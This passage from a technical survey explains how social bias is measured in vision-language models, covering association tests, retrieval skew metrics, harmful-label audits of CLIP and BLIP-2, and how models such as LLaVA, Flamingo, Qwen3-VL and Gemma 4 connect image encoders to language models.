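*Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases* (Steed and Caliskan, 2020) applied the same formulas to embeddings of pictures instead of words. It tested iGPT and SimCLRv2, two image models trained without labels or captions. Both models associated men with careers and women with family, with effect sizes of 0.62 and 0.74. Of 15 biases known from human tests, 8 appeared in at least one of the models. Steed and Caliskan warn that only the sign of an effect, not its size, can be compared with the human results.

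In a joint-embedding model, the sets can also mix modalities, for example photographs as targets and words as attributes. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) runs the tests across several such combinations.

### A large effect from four images

Suppose two images of one group have association scores of 0.03 and 0.01, and two images of another group have −0.01 and −0.03. The group means are 0.02 and −0.02, so they differ by 0.04. The standard deviation of the four scores, using n − 1 in the denominator, is 0.0258. The effect size is 0.04/0.0258 = 1.55, and by convention anything above 0.8 is large.

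There are six ways to split four images into two pairs:

| Scores in the first pair | Scores in the second pair | Difference between sums |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03, 0.01 | −0.01, −0.03 | 0.08 (observed) |
| 0.03, −0.01 | 0.01, −0.03 | 0.04 |
| 0.03, −0.03 | 0.01, −0.01 | 0 |
| 0.01, −0.01 | 0.03, −0.03 | 0 |
| 0.01, −0.03 | 0.03, −0.01 | −0.04 |
| −0.01, −0.03 | 0.03, 0.01 | −0.08 |

Only the observed split reaches 0.08, so p = 1/6, or about 0.17. With two images per group, p can never be lower than that, however biased the model is. The minimum is 1/20 with three images per group and 1/70 with four. A large effect size can therefore rest on too little data, and a high p-value from a tiny sample is not evidence of fairness. Steed and Caliskan used only four images per group in their disability test and six in their test of attitudes to Black and white Americans. Neither test gave a significant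 result, and the researchers suspect the samples were too small.

The effect size also doesn't measure how much the bias matters in use. If all four scores were a hundred times smaller, d would still be 1.55. But if A and B each contain one word, a score of 0.03 in CLIP, which has a temperature of 0.01, gives odds of 20 to 1 for the first word, while a score of 0.0003 gives odds of 1.03 to 1. A study should report the raw differences along with d.

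WEAT can also find bias where there is none. *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) explains that the permutation test is used because an effect size may be an artefact of how the vectors happen to be distributed. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a proof that WEAT systematically overestimates bias. Steed and Caliskan checked their significance test by shuffling the pictures from the flower and insect test 1,000 times and got false positives at about the expected rate (10.3% at a threshold of 0.1 and 1.2% at 0.01).

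That check doesn't cover every kind of error. *Privacy-preserving Object Detection* (2021) ran the same image test on a network with random weights, which cannot have learned any stereotypes, and still found significant effects in some categories. Even an untrained network responds to brightness and background colour, so two sets of photographs that differ in these can produce an effect. The permutation test won't rule this out, because the difference between the sets is real even though it isn't a social bias. Running the test on an untrained copy of the model is a control that takes little compute.

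### Who appears in the search results

Berg, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away*, applied WEAT to CLIP and found the results unstable. The gender effect had opposite signs on FairFace and UTKFace, another set of face photographs, and small changes in the wording of the text could also reverse it. They instead used measures from research on search engines.

For a group g, let p be its share of the top k results and q its desired share. Then

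Skew@k = ln(p/q)

and MaxSkew@k is the largest skew among all groups. If a query returns 630 men and 370 women in the top 1,000, and the desired shares are equal, the skew is ln(0.63/0.50) = 0.23 for men and ln(0.37/0.50) = −0.30 for women. MaxSkew@1000 is therefore 0.23.

Berg and colleagues measured almost exactly this value, 0.233, for one version of CLIP (ViT-B/16) on FairFace. They averaged over queries such as "a photo of a smart person", and the average corresponds to about 63% of the results showing the same gender. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (2026) still uses the measure and reports 0.229 for the same version.

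MaxSkew ignores the order of the results within the top k. Normalised discounted cumulative KL-divergence (NDKL) takes it into account by comparing the group shares with the desired shares after every result, and giving early positions more weight:

NDKL = (1/Z) Σᵢ KL(Dᵢ ‖ D) / log₂(i + 1)

Here Dᵢ is the distribution of groups in the first i results, D is the desired distribution, and Z is the sum of the weights 1/log₂(i + 1). The KL-divergence, Σ Dᵢ(g) ln[Dᵢ(g)/D(g)] over the groups g, is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they diverge.

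Take two rankings of four photographs, with equal desired shares:

| Ranking | KL after 1, 2, 3 and 4 results | NDKL | MaxSkew@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| man, man, woman, woman | 0.69, 0.69, 0.06, 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| man, woman, man, woman | 0.69, 0, 0.06, 0 | 0.28 | 0 |

The rankings are equally fair by MaxSkew@4, but NDKL penalises the one that puts both men first. NDKL would also be 0.45 if both women came first, so it measures imbalance but not its direction. It cannot reach zero, because the first result always belongs to a single group, though this matters little in a long list.

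Both measures depend on the number of groups. With equal desired shares, MaxSkew can be at most ln 2 = 0.69 for two groups and ln 7 = 1.95 for seven. Berg and colleagues point out that CLIP's racial bias on FairFace, at 0.549, is more than twice its gender bias. But racial bias is 28% of its possible maximum, while gender bias is 34%. Comparisons between attributes therefore need some adjustment for the number of groups.

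### So-B-IT and the side effects of debiasing

Most early tests used short lists of words. *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* introduced So-B-IT, a taxonomy of 374 words in categories such as occupation, criminal justice, religion, appearance and behaviour. The abstract mentions ten categories, but the full word list shows nine. The researchers took words from earlier studies and asked GPT-3.5 for more, keeping about 40% of its suggestions.

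They put each word into a caption, such as "a photo of an ambitious person", and retrieved the 100 FairFace images closest to it. They then computed the normalised entropy of the groups in those images, which is 1 when every group appears equally often and 0 when only one appears. A result with 80 men and 20 women scores 0.72. They also computed an association score for each caption c and group G:

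C-ASC(c, G) = (mean cosine of c with images in G − mean cosine of c with all other images) / standard deviation over all images

This resembles d, but it uses one caption where WEAT uses two attribute sets.

The study tested four CLIP models. Gender bias was strongest for occupations, and racial bias for religion, politics and education. OpenCLIP, an openly trained version, had the least racial bias of the four but the most gender bias. It associated "ambitious" with men (0.53), "bossy" with women (0.60) and "terrorist" with Middle Eastern faces (1.05). More than half of its results for "homemaker" were Indian women, who would make up about 7% of a balanced result. Measuring gender or race alone would not have shown that this association was specific to Indian women.

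One of the four, DebiasCLIP, is a CLIP model that Berg and colleagues adjusted to reduce gender bias. They added tokens to the start of each text query and trained them so that a second network could no longer predict a person's gender from the similarity scores. DebiasCLIP had the least gender bias in the So-B-IT study but the most racial bias. Compared with the original CLIP, it associated positive words such as "ambitious" and "rich" more strongly with white people and less strongly with Southeast Asian people. The study concludes that removing one bias can make a model rely more on another.

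Berg and colleagues instead found that their gender debiasing reduced racial bias, lowering MaxSkew by 40% and NDKL by 45%. They compared the same model before and after training, whereas the So-B-IT study compared DebiasCLIP, which is built on ViT-B/16, with an original CLIP built on ViT-B/32. The choice of base model alone affects the scores. In Berg and colleagues' tests, the unmodified versions had gender MaxSkews of 0.233 and 0.185. The So-B-IT study also used many more words and looked only at the top 100 results. It gives good evidence that a model debiased for gender can remain strongly biased by race, but weaker evidence that the debiasing caused the increase in racial bias. Either way, a debiased model needs testing on attributes other than the one its developers targeted.

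### Harmful labels

In *Evaluating CLIP*, Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) ran the early audit of non-human labels that Lee and colleagues describe. They had OpenAI's ViT-L/14 version of CLIP classify 10,000 FairFace photographs using 14 labels that combined race and gender, four non-human labels ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan") and three crime-related labels ("thief", "criminal", "suspicious person"). CLIP gave 4.9% of the photographs a non-human label. It gave a crime-related label to 16.5% of the men and 9.8% of the women.

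Berg and colleagues repeated the test with the smaller ViT-B/16 version and the template "a photo of a". The figures are the percentages of faces that received each kind of label.

| Apparent race | Crime, Agarwal and colleagues | Crime, Berg and colleagues | Non-human, Agarwal and colleagues | Non-human, Berg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 16.4 | 3.0 | 14.4 | 0.2 |
| White | 24.9 | 26.9 | 5.5 | 0.2 |
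| Indian | 24.4 | 2.7 | 7.6 | 0.0 |
| Latino | 10.8 | 4.8 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7 | 8.8 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| East Asian | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

The non-human labels nearly disappeared in the repeat. Agarwal and colleagues don't say whether they used a template, so the change could be due to the wording, the model or both.

White faces had the highest rate of crime-related labels both times, which is odd because in retrieval tests such words are associated with other groups. Competition between labels may explain this. CLIP assigns "thief" only when that label scores higher than every race and gender label, and the So-B-IT study notes that CLIP matches White people to the label "white" less readily than it matches other groups to theirs. In that case, the test partly measures how well the harmless labels fit.

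Agarwal and colleagues showed how much the results depend on the list of labels. When they added the label "child", the share of 10- to 19-year-olds given a harmful label fell from 29.5% to 14.7%, while the share among people in their thirties barely changed (13.9% to 13.4%). The results also depend on the probability threshold for counting a label. On photographs of members of the US Congress, labels with a probability above 4% were mostly words like "lawmaker" for both genders. When the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" appeared for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men.

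Hazirbas, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models*, had better information about the people in the pictures because they used Casual Conversations, a set of videos whose participants gave their own age and gender. The newer version has 5,567 participants from seven countries. The labels were ImageNet's 1,000 categories plus "people" and "face". They counted 20 labels as harmful: 18 primates, "pig" and "cockroach". A result was harmful if most of a model's top five labels were among those 20.

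| Group | CLIP | BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cisgender women | 57.5% | 33.6% |
| Cisgender men | 27.5% | 45.7% |
| Darkest skin tone | 72.9% | 44.5% |
| Lighter skin tones | 21.6% | 6.7% |

The CLIP figures for gender come from the ViT-B/32 version, and those for skin tone are averages. The two models have opposite gender gaps, but both do much worse on darker skin.

These rates are far higher than the 4.9% in the earlier audit, probably in part because of the scoring rule. Only two labels counted as human, so at least three of the top five had to be non-human even if the model recognised every face. The differences between groups are more informative than the rates.

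Whether CLIP or BLIP-2 has the worse disparity by skin tone depends on whether one compares ratios or differences, so a study should report both. Hazirbas and colleagues conclude that BLIP-2 is worse, because its rate is nearly seven times higher for the darkest skin, while CLIP's is a little over three times higher. However, the gap in percentage points is larger for CLIP (51 against 38), and CLIP's rate is higher for both groups.

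They also weighted each harmful label by the model's confidence. This made BLIP-2 look better than every CLIP model, and larger CLIP models look worse than smaller ones. I trust this result less, because their formula applies a softmax to the similarities without a temperature, and different models' similarities may not be on the same scale.

 

Covering the face with a mask sharply reduced harmful labels in every model, which suggests that the models were responding to the nose and mouth rather than to the setting.

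### Faces and occupations, with a label-swap null

*Vision-Language Models display a strong gender bias* tests four CLIP encoders on 220 photographs of faces, split evenly by apparent gender. For each phrase, such as "truck driver", it computes the mean cosine similarity with photographs of men minus the mean cosine similarity with photographs of women. A positive score means the phrase lies closer to the photographs of men. The study adds two useful statistical checks to this simple association test.

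The first check is a bootstrap. The researchers draw a new sample of faces from each gender, with replacement, recompute the score, and repeat this 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results forms an interval that shows how much the score depends on which faces were in the set. For categories of phrases, they resample the phrases instead.

The other check is a label-swap null. They pool all the faces, randomly split them into two groups of the original sizes, and recompute the scores. Random groups differ slightly by chance, so the average absolute score is above zero even without gender bias. The observed average was 1.84 to 2.00 times this null value, depending on the encoder. Unlike a p-value, this ratio doesn't show how often a random split produced a score at least as high as the observed score.

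The design is sound, but the published numbers are not reliable:

| Category | Score | Published 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic labour | 1.180 | 0.097 to 0.080 |
| Professional roles | 0.835 | −0.284 to 0.110 |
| Physical labour | 0.297 | 0.034 to 0.208 |
| Emotional labour | −0.178 | −0.674 to −0.104 |
| Cognitive labour | −0.410 | −0.184 to −0.008 |
| Technical labour | −0.898 | −0.012 to 0.080 |

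The study's method is worth copying, but its results are weak evidence about CLIP. Five of the six intervals don't contain their own score, and one has its limits in the wrong order. A score of 1.180 is implausible as a difference between mean cosines, because even if the mean cosine with men were 1, the mean with women would have to be −0.18. The paper gives the number of phrases as 150 in one place and 320 in another. Its category scores associate technical labour with women and domestic labour with men, but its lists of individual phrases associate "engineer" with men and "caregiver" with women.

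### Word lists and face datasets

A test can only find associations with the words on its list, and some words make poor probes. The So-B-IT study argues that because each FairFace image shows only a face, any association must come from the model's own bias. That holds for "terrorist" but not for "happy", "old" or "groomed", which describe things a photograph can show. Berg and colleagues avoided some of this problem by leaving out words tied to facial expressions, such as "happy" and "sad". So-B-IT's occupation list also includes gendered words such as "actress", "waitress" and "policeman", and the occupation most associated with men was "delivery man". A model that has learned the meanings of these words should return an uneven result, so they probably account for part of the high gender bias in that category.

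The choice of prompts changes the result even when the words are suitable. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* reports gender MaxSkews between 0.195 and 0.338 for a single version of CLIP under different prompts. That range is wider than the one Berg and colleagues found across the four original CLIP versions they compared (0.185 to 0.233).

The choice of face dataset matters at least as much. The same CLIP model scored 0.233 on FairFace but only 0.034 on UTKFace, which corresponds to one gender making up about 63% of the results on FairFace and 52% on UTKFace. Berg and colleagues prefer ranking measures because they are more stable than WEAT. MaxSkew does keep the same sign across datasets, but only because it can't be negative when the shares add up to one, and its size differs sevenfold between these two datasets. A single MaxSkew value therefore describes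 the combination of a model, a set of prompts and a set of faces.

FairFace's labels are also crowd workers' guesses, and they include only two genders and seven racial groups. Self-reported labels, like those for age and gender in Casual Conversations, are better but harder to collect because they require willing participants.

### What the modality gap does to these tests

Because of the modality gap, the attribute sets A and B in an association test should both contain images or both contain texts. Subtracting the similarity to one set from the similarity to the other then removes much of the gap's effect. If A held photographs and B held words, every score would mostly reflect the gap.

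Tests that use one phrase at a time, such as C-ASC and the face-and-occupation score, have no second attribute to subtract. Let m and w be the average embeddings of the men's and women's photographs, and write a phrase's embedding as c + r, where c is the average of all text embeddings and r is what is particular to the phrase. Then

score = (m − w) · (c + r) = (m − w) · c + (m − w) · r

The first term is the same for every phrase. If men's photographs lie closer to text in general, every phrase will seem somewhat associated with men, even a neutral one such as "a photo of a person". Subtracting the score of a neutral phrase removes this term.

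The So-B-IT results contain a possible example. In OpenCLIP, even the political word most associated with Black people had a negative score (−0.07), and the model retrieved few Black or Latino people for almost any word about behaviour. The study interprets this as a risk of erasure, in which a system fails to describe some groups at all. A shared term like the one above could produce the same pattern. The pattern would still be harmful, because someone searching for photographs would see few Black people. Researchers should remove the shared term to measure a particular word's associations, and keep it to measure who appears in the results.

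Subtraction does not remove every effect of the gap. The size of the gap affects CLIP's fairness results, so two models with different gaps may differ on a bias test for reasons that have little to do with stereotypes.

### Distance from real use

A balanced collection of cropped faces helps isolate the model's contribution, since any skew in the results can't come from the collection. But few people search such a collection for "a dishonest person". Real photo libraries have their own imbalances, and the clothes, rooms and other people in the photos also affect the ranking. The So-B-IT study acknowledges that its short captions and close-up faces may not represent actual applications.

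Equal shares of each demographic group are not always the right standard for search results. Berg and colleagues give the example of a search for 19th-century dockworkers, where one would expect mostly men. They apply their measures only to queries that they think should be independent of demographics, such as "a good person", and acknowledge that choosing these queries is a value judgement.

Human judgements can help check these measurements. *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026) extends association tests to generated videos, using CLIP to measure the associations. Human annotators counted the men and the European Americans they saw, and their counts agreed with the direction of the CLIP-based effects. This agreement supports the direction of the effects but not their size.

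Retrieval and label tests are closer to real use than association tests because they measure something a user could see. Whether an association in the embeddings predicts what a system later does must be tested separately, as *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025) does for retrieval. A developer of a photo search engine can apply the same MaxSkew calculation to their own collection and their users' actual queries, using each group's share of the relevant photographs as the reference.

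## How does a model that turns images into text work?

An image-to-text model generates text about an image, whereas a joint-embedding model can only score texts that someone supplies. The wording of the generated text depends on an image encoder, a language model and usually several rounds of further training, any of which can introduce a social bias.

The captioning models of the mid-2010s were simpler. A convolutional network, which slides small learned filters across a picture, turned a photograph into a list of numbers. A recurrent network, which handles a sequence one word at a time, then wrote a caption from those numbers. Developers trained these models on photographs captioned by human annotators, such as those in COCO, so the models learned how to describe men and women largely from the annotators. Early systems for answering questions about pictures had a similar layout. *Visual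 Question Answering* (Huynh, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical system, in which one network encodes the image and another encodes the question. The system combines the two results, for example by multiplying them element by element, and a decoder produces the answer.

### One photograph through LLaVA

Most open image-to-text models now use a small connector to join an existing image encoder to an existing large language model. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first LLaVA, which joins CLIP's image encoder to Vicuna, an open chat model. The improved version, LLaVA-1.5 (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*), processes a photograph and a question in five steps.

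1. It resizes the photograph to 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. This gives 24 rows of 24 patches, or 576.
2. CLIP's image encoder turns the patches into 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each.
3. The connector maps each vector to the length of the language model's word embeddings, which is 4,096 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter version.
4. The model looks up the embeddings of the question's tokens and places them after the 576 image vectors in a single sequence. With a ten-token question, about 98% of the sequence comes from the photograph.
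5. The language model generates tokens one at a time until it produces one that ends the answer.

The connector in the first LLaVA is a single learned matrix, W. It multiplies the encoder's patch vectors, Z, and the language model receives the result, H = W·Z. LLaVA-1.5 uses a two-layer network instead, with about 21 million parameters, or 0.3% of the 7-billion-parameter model.

LLaVA represents an image with CLIP's patch vectors from just before the last layer, and it leaves out CLIP's text encoder. Association tests on CLIP instead measure the single vector that CLIP uses to compare a whole image with text. CLIP takes this vector after the last layer and projects it into the space it shares with text. The tests therefore examine numbers that LLaVA's language model never receives, although most of the same network produced them. Liu and colleagues found that taking the patch vectors from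 before the last layer gave 90.9% accuracy on a set of science questions, against 90.0% with the last layer. They suspect that the last layer concentrates on global properties of the image and loses some detail.

The order of image and question also matters, because each position in the language model can use only earlier positions. The question can therefore affect how the model processes the image patches only if it comes first. LLaVA's developers chose the order at random during training, but a bias test should keep it fixed.

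### The next-token loss

For an image v, a prompt q and a correct answer made of tokens a₁ to a_L, the loss is

L = −Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | v, q, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁)

The sum covers only the tokens of the answer. The model gets no penalty for failing to predict the image or the question.

Suppose every training caption for a person in hospital scrubs contains either "nurse" or "doctor", and "nurse" appears in 80% of the captions for women and 40% of those for men. If the model gives "nurse" a probability of 0.8 for a photograph of a woman in scrubs, the loss for that token is 0.22 when the caption's word is "nurse" and 1.61 when it is "doctor". The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities for "nurse" match its frequency in the captions, 0.8 for women and 0.4 for men. The loss is the same whether those frequencies reflect the people's real jobs or the annotators' assumptions.

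The way the model picks words can then widen the gap. If it always picks the more probable word, it will call every woman a nurse and every man a doctor. A gap of 40 percentage points in the training captions becomes a gap of 100 points in the output, even though the model's probabilities match the captions exactly. Sampling words in proportion to their probabilities would keep the gap at 40 points, so a study of generated text needs to report how the model picked its words.

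Developers also choose how much long answers count in training. *InternVL3.5* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) divides each token's loss by the square root of the number of tokens in the answer, then normalises the weights. A 400-token description therefore counts twice as much as a 100-token one, instead of four times as much.

### Which parts change during training

LLaVA's training has two stages. In the first, Liu and colleagues froze the encoder and the language model and trained only the connector, on 595,000 web images with their original captions. Each prompt asked for a brief description. In the second stage, they kept the encoder frozen and trained the connector and the language model together on 158,000 sample answers to questions and instructions. The first stage lets the language model use the image vectors, and skipping it lowered accuracy on the science questions by 5.1 points.

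This recipe takes little compute. Training LLaVA-1.5 took about 6 hours for the first stage and 20 for the second on eight graphics processors. Many newer models start the same way but later train the encoder too. For example, *GroundAnything* (2026), a model for locating objects, trains only the connector in its first stage, then trains every part on text and images together in later stages.

A bias measurement of the original encoder still applies to the encoder in the finished model if it stays frozen, but developers who train it further need to repeat the measurement on the new weights. The same applies to the language model. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) attaches an image encoder to GLM-5.2, a large language model, by training only a small connector, so the language model keeps all the weights it learned from text, including any stereotypes in them.

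### Three kinds of connector

LLaVA's connector passes one vector per image patch to the language model. BLIP-2's Q-Former instead condenses the image to 32 vectors, which go before the prompt. The Q-Former's learned queries exchange information with one another and take information from the image encoder's output through cross-attention, in which the queries come from one sequence and the keys and values from another.

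The Q-Former outputs 32 vectors whatever the image resolution. For a 224-pixel image, it reduces 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers to 32 vectors of 768, about a tenth as many numbers. Li and colleagues intended this bottleneck to keep the visual information most relevant to text. If captions often mention gender and seldom mention a name badge, the 32 vectors are more likely to include gender than the badge, and the language model can only guess at what they leave out.

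*Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022) condenses each image or video to 64 vectors and inserts new cross-attention layers between the layers of a frozen language model. In these new layers, the words supply the queries, and the visual vectors supply the keys and values. Each new layer multiplies its output by tanh(α) before adding it to the language model's own signal. The learned number α starts at zero, so at first the image has no effect and the model produces exactly what the text-only model would. The image gradually begins to influence the output as α changes during training.

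| Model | Connector | Vectors per image | Where they enter | Trained parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | Two-layer network | 576 | Input sequence | About 21 million in the connector |
| BLIP-2 | Q-Former | 32 | Input sequence, before the prompt | 188 million |
| Flamingo, 80B | Condensing module and cross-attention layers | 64 | Inside the language model | 10.2 billion |

Besides captioned images and videos, Flamingo learned from about 43 million web pages that mix text and pictures. A user can therefore show it several example images with answers before asking about a new one. At each word, the cross-attention layers use only the most recent image, and information about earlier images reaches the word through the language model's ordinary attention.

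The evidence on which connector is best is mixed. Alayrac and colleagues found that their condensing module worked better than a plain transformer or a small network. In the LLaVA-1.5 study, a model with a small network beat InstructBLIP, a successor to BLIP-2 that uses a Q-Former. On questions that visually impaired people asked about their own photographs, LLaVA-1.5 scored 50.0 and InstructBLIP 34.5, both with 7-billion-parameter language models. But LLaVA-1.5 also used larger images and trained its language model on the instructions, while InstructBLIP trained only the Q-Former.

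A cleaner comparison within the LLaVA-1.5 study suggests that the connector matters less than the language model. Replacing the single matrix with a two-layer network raised the score on MM-Vet, a benchmark of open-ended questions, from 26.3 to 27.8. Moving from a 7-billion to a 13-billion-parameter language model raised it from 31.1 to 36.1. Small networks have become the most common connector in open models, but *Granite Embedding Vision R2* (2026) still uses a small Q-Former to condense patches in an embedding model for document pages.

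### How much comes from the picture?

A model may answer a question about an image fluently while making little use of the image. Liu and colleagues tested a text-only version of GPT-4 on multiple-choice science questions. Among the questions that came with an image, it correctly answered 70.8% without receiving the images. LLaVA, which did receive them, correctly answered 88.0%.

*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* pairs every test with a blind control, in which the same model gets the same text without the image. The difference in accuracy measures what the image adds. The same control would be useful in a bias study. If a model calls the person in a photograph "he" whenever the question mentions an engineer, and still does so without the photograph, the stereotype probably comes from the language model.

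Models can also recognise the objects in an image but get the relations between them wrong. LLaVA was shown a fridge containing strawberries, plain yogurt and blueberry yogurt, and said there was strawberry-flavoured yogurt inside. Its developers compare this to treating the image as a "bag of patches". A model that makes the same mistake with two people could attribute one person's clothes or job to the other.

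### Instruction tuning

The second stage of LLaVA's training is instruction tuning, which trains a model on sample requests and good responses to them. Without it, the model mostly writes short captions, whatever the request.

Liu and colleagues had a text-only version of GPT-4 write the samples. They gave it captions of COCO photographs, lists of the objects in each photograph with their coordinates, and a few examples written by hand. GPT-4 produced 58,000 conversations, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 answers that required reasoning, all worded as if it could see the picture.

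Instruction tuning raised LLaVA's score from 21.5 to 85.1 on a test of 90 questions, where 100 would match the quality of GPT-4's answers after reading a description of the image. GPT-4 both wrote the training answers and graded the test, so it may have favoured answers in its own style, which makes the size of the gain less certain than its direction. The encoder and connector design were the same with and without instruction tuning, so training data alone can greatly change a model's answers about an image.

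Unlike a plain captioner, which learns only from descriptions by people who saw the photograph, LLaVA also learns from GPT-4's guesses about photographs that GPT-4 never saw. If a caption mentioned "a person in a suit" and GPT-4 wrote about a businessman, LLaVA would learn to add the gender and the job. Liu and colleagues did not measure how often this happened.

Instruction data also affects how a model answers test questions. The first LLaVA tended to say "yes" to any yes-or-no question because its training data contained few of them. If asked whether each person in a set of photographs looked dishonest, such a model might say "yes" for everyone, and the equal rates across groups would hide any difference in the probability it gave to "yes". InstructBLIP's answers could be too short. When a user asked it to explain in detail whether a picture was unusual, it replied only "yes". For LLaVA-1.5,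 Liu and colleagues added training questions with short answers and ended each question with the instruction "Answer the question using a single word or phrase."

### Preference training

Many models go through a further stage that rewards some answers over others. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the training data consists of a prompt x, which can include an image, with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. The loss is

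L = −log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)) ] )

Here π is the probability under the current model, π₀ is the probability under a frozen copy from before this stage, β sets the strength of the effect, and σ is the same function as in SigLIP's loss. At the start, π equals π₀ and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the model makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

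Wang and colleagues combine DPO with two other losses, one that scores each answer's quality separately and the usual next-token loss. They then move to online reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to the same prompt and a reward function scores them. Each answer's advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of all r) / standard deviation of all r

where rᵢ is its reward. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If the reward function gives a stereotyped description and a neutral one the same score, training has no reason to prefer the neutral one.

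Bordes and colleagues describe LLaVA-RLHF, which uses this stage to reduce hallucination, meaning descriptions of things that aren't in the image. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team used reinforcement learning partly to correct false expectations, training the model on tasks such as counting objects in pictures where the expected number is wrong. Similar training might help with stereotypes, which are also expectations that can override what a picture shows, but the tasks the team names are counting and reading clocks.

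Preference training can teach a model to hedge or refuse when someone asks about a stranger's character. Such a model may give few stereotyped answers because it has learned not to answer, while the associations remain in its probabilities. A plain captioner has no such training, and a researcher can compare its output directly with the captions it learned from.

### Open models of 2025 and 2026

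Qwen3-VL, first released in September 2025, keeps the three-part design and uses SigLIP 2 as its encoder. The connector merges each two-by-two block of patches into one vector. A technique called DeepStack also takes features from three levels of the encoder and adds them to the first three layers of the language model. The team first trained the connector alone on 67 billion tokens, then all parts on about 2.1 trillion.

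Other models wrote or judged much of Qwen3-VL's training data. An earlier Qwen model rewrote the web captions in more detail, reward models based on earlier Qwen models filtered the sample answers, and Qwen models scored open-ended answers during reinforcement learning. If those models describe men and women differently, Qwen3-VL could learn the difference at any of these steps, and someone checking only the original web captions would not find it.

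Shanghai AI Laboratory released InternVL3.5 in August 2025, in sizes from 1 billion to 241 billion parameters. It pairs the laboratory's own image encoders with language models from the Qwen3 and GPT-OSS families. Wang and colleagues trained all parts together from the start of multimodal training. A faster version, InternVL3.5-Flash, estimates how much information each region of an image contains and compresses the less informative regions four times more. This halves the number of visual tokens with almost no loss of performance on benchmarks.

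Google's Gemma 4 compresses images further by averaging each three-by-three block of patches into one vector, according to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). Gemma 4's encoder has 150 million or 550 million parameters, depending on the model.

| Model | Patches per visual token | Pixels per visual token, after resizing |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 1 | 14 × 14 |
| InternVL3.5 | 4 | 28 × 28 |
| InternVL3.5-Flash | 4 or 16 | 28 × 28 or 56 × 56 |
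| Qwen3-VL | 4 | 32 × 32 |
| Gemma 4 | 9 | 48 × 48 |

A face in the background of a group photograph might fill only one or two of Gemma 4's tokens. With so little visual detail, the model probably has to rely more on context to guess a person's gender or age, so bias results could depend on image resolution. The models also handle resolution differently, and the pixel counts in the table alone don't show which one captures a face in the most detail.

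Developers treat the encoder differently even in models with the same overall design. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) notes that Gemma 3 kept its SigLIP encoder frozen, while InternVL3 trained its encoder jointly with the language model. An audit of SigLIP would therefore also describe the encoder in Gemma 3. But the Qwen team changed SigLIP 2 for Qwen3-VL, so an audit of the original SigLIP 2 could be out of date for that model.

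Qwen3.5, from 2026, drops DeepStack. *Revisiting Change VQA in Remote Sensing* (2026) explains that the model passes visual features to the language model once, at the input, and a redesigned decoder does the remaining processing. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes a related model that also takes in audio and can reply in speech.

Developers often call such models "native", but the word has at least two meanings. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) describes Qwen3.5 as natively trained because it learned from mixed text, images and video, though it still has a separate vision encoder. *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) reserves "native fusion" for models that feed image patches into the decoder after only a linear transformation. These models have no separate encoder for researchers to test.

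The boundary between processing an image and generating text can also be unclear inside the network. *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) found that the early and middle layers of Gemma 4 12B behave like an image encoder. Disrupting the image tokens strongly affected the output up to layer 22, near the middle of the network. In Chameleon, a unified model, this effect began to weaken at layers 8 to 11. To measure a model's internal representation of a face, researchers therefore have to find the right layers for that model.

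### What closed models disclose

The developers of leading closed models publish much less. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4 in 2023, it confirmed that the model takes images and text as input and produces text, but withheld the architecture, model size and training data. Later that year, Google disclosed somewhat more about its first Gemini models, but not enough for outsiders to reconstruct the connector or the data. It said the models were transformer decoders trained jointly on text, images, audio and video, with visual encoding based partly on Flamingo.

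A researcher who finds a stereotyped answer in an open model such as InternVL3.5 can run the image encoder separately, remove the image, or compare the model with the language model it started from. With a closed model, the researcher can usually only remove the image.

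## How is social bias measured in a model that answers in text?

Researchers can measure bias in an image-to-text model from the text it writes, the probability it assigns to each word, or its hidden states, which are the vectors its layers compute for each token. These measures can give different results for the same photograph. For example, a model may describe a florist as "a person", give "he" a higher probability than "she", and represent the picture with vectors that are closer to those for words about women than to those for words about men.

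### Gender words in captions

The simplest caption measure checks whether the model names the right gender. In *Women also Snowboard*, Burns, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) labelled COCO photographs "man" if at least one human caption used that word and none used "woman", and "woman" in the reverse case. The error rate is the share of photographs for which the model names the wrong gender. Neutral words such as "person" don't count as errors, because the researchers wanted models to avoid guessing when gender isn't visible. They also compared the ratio of women to men in the model's captions with the ratio in the human captions.

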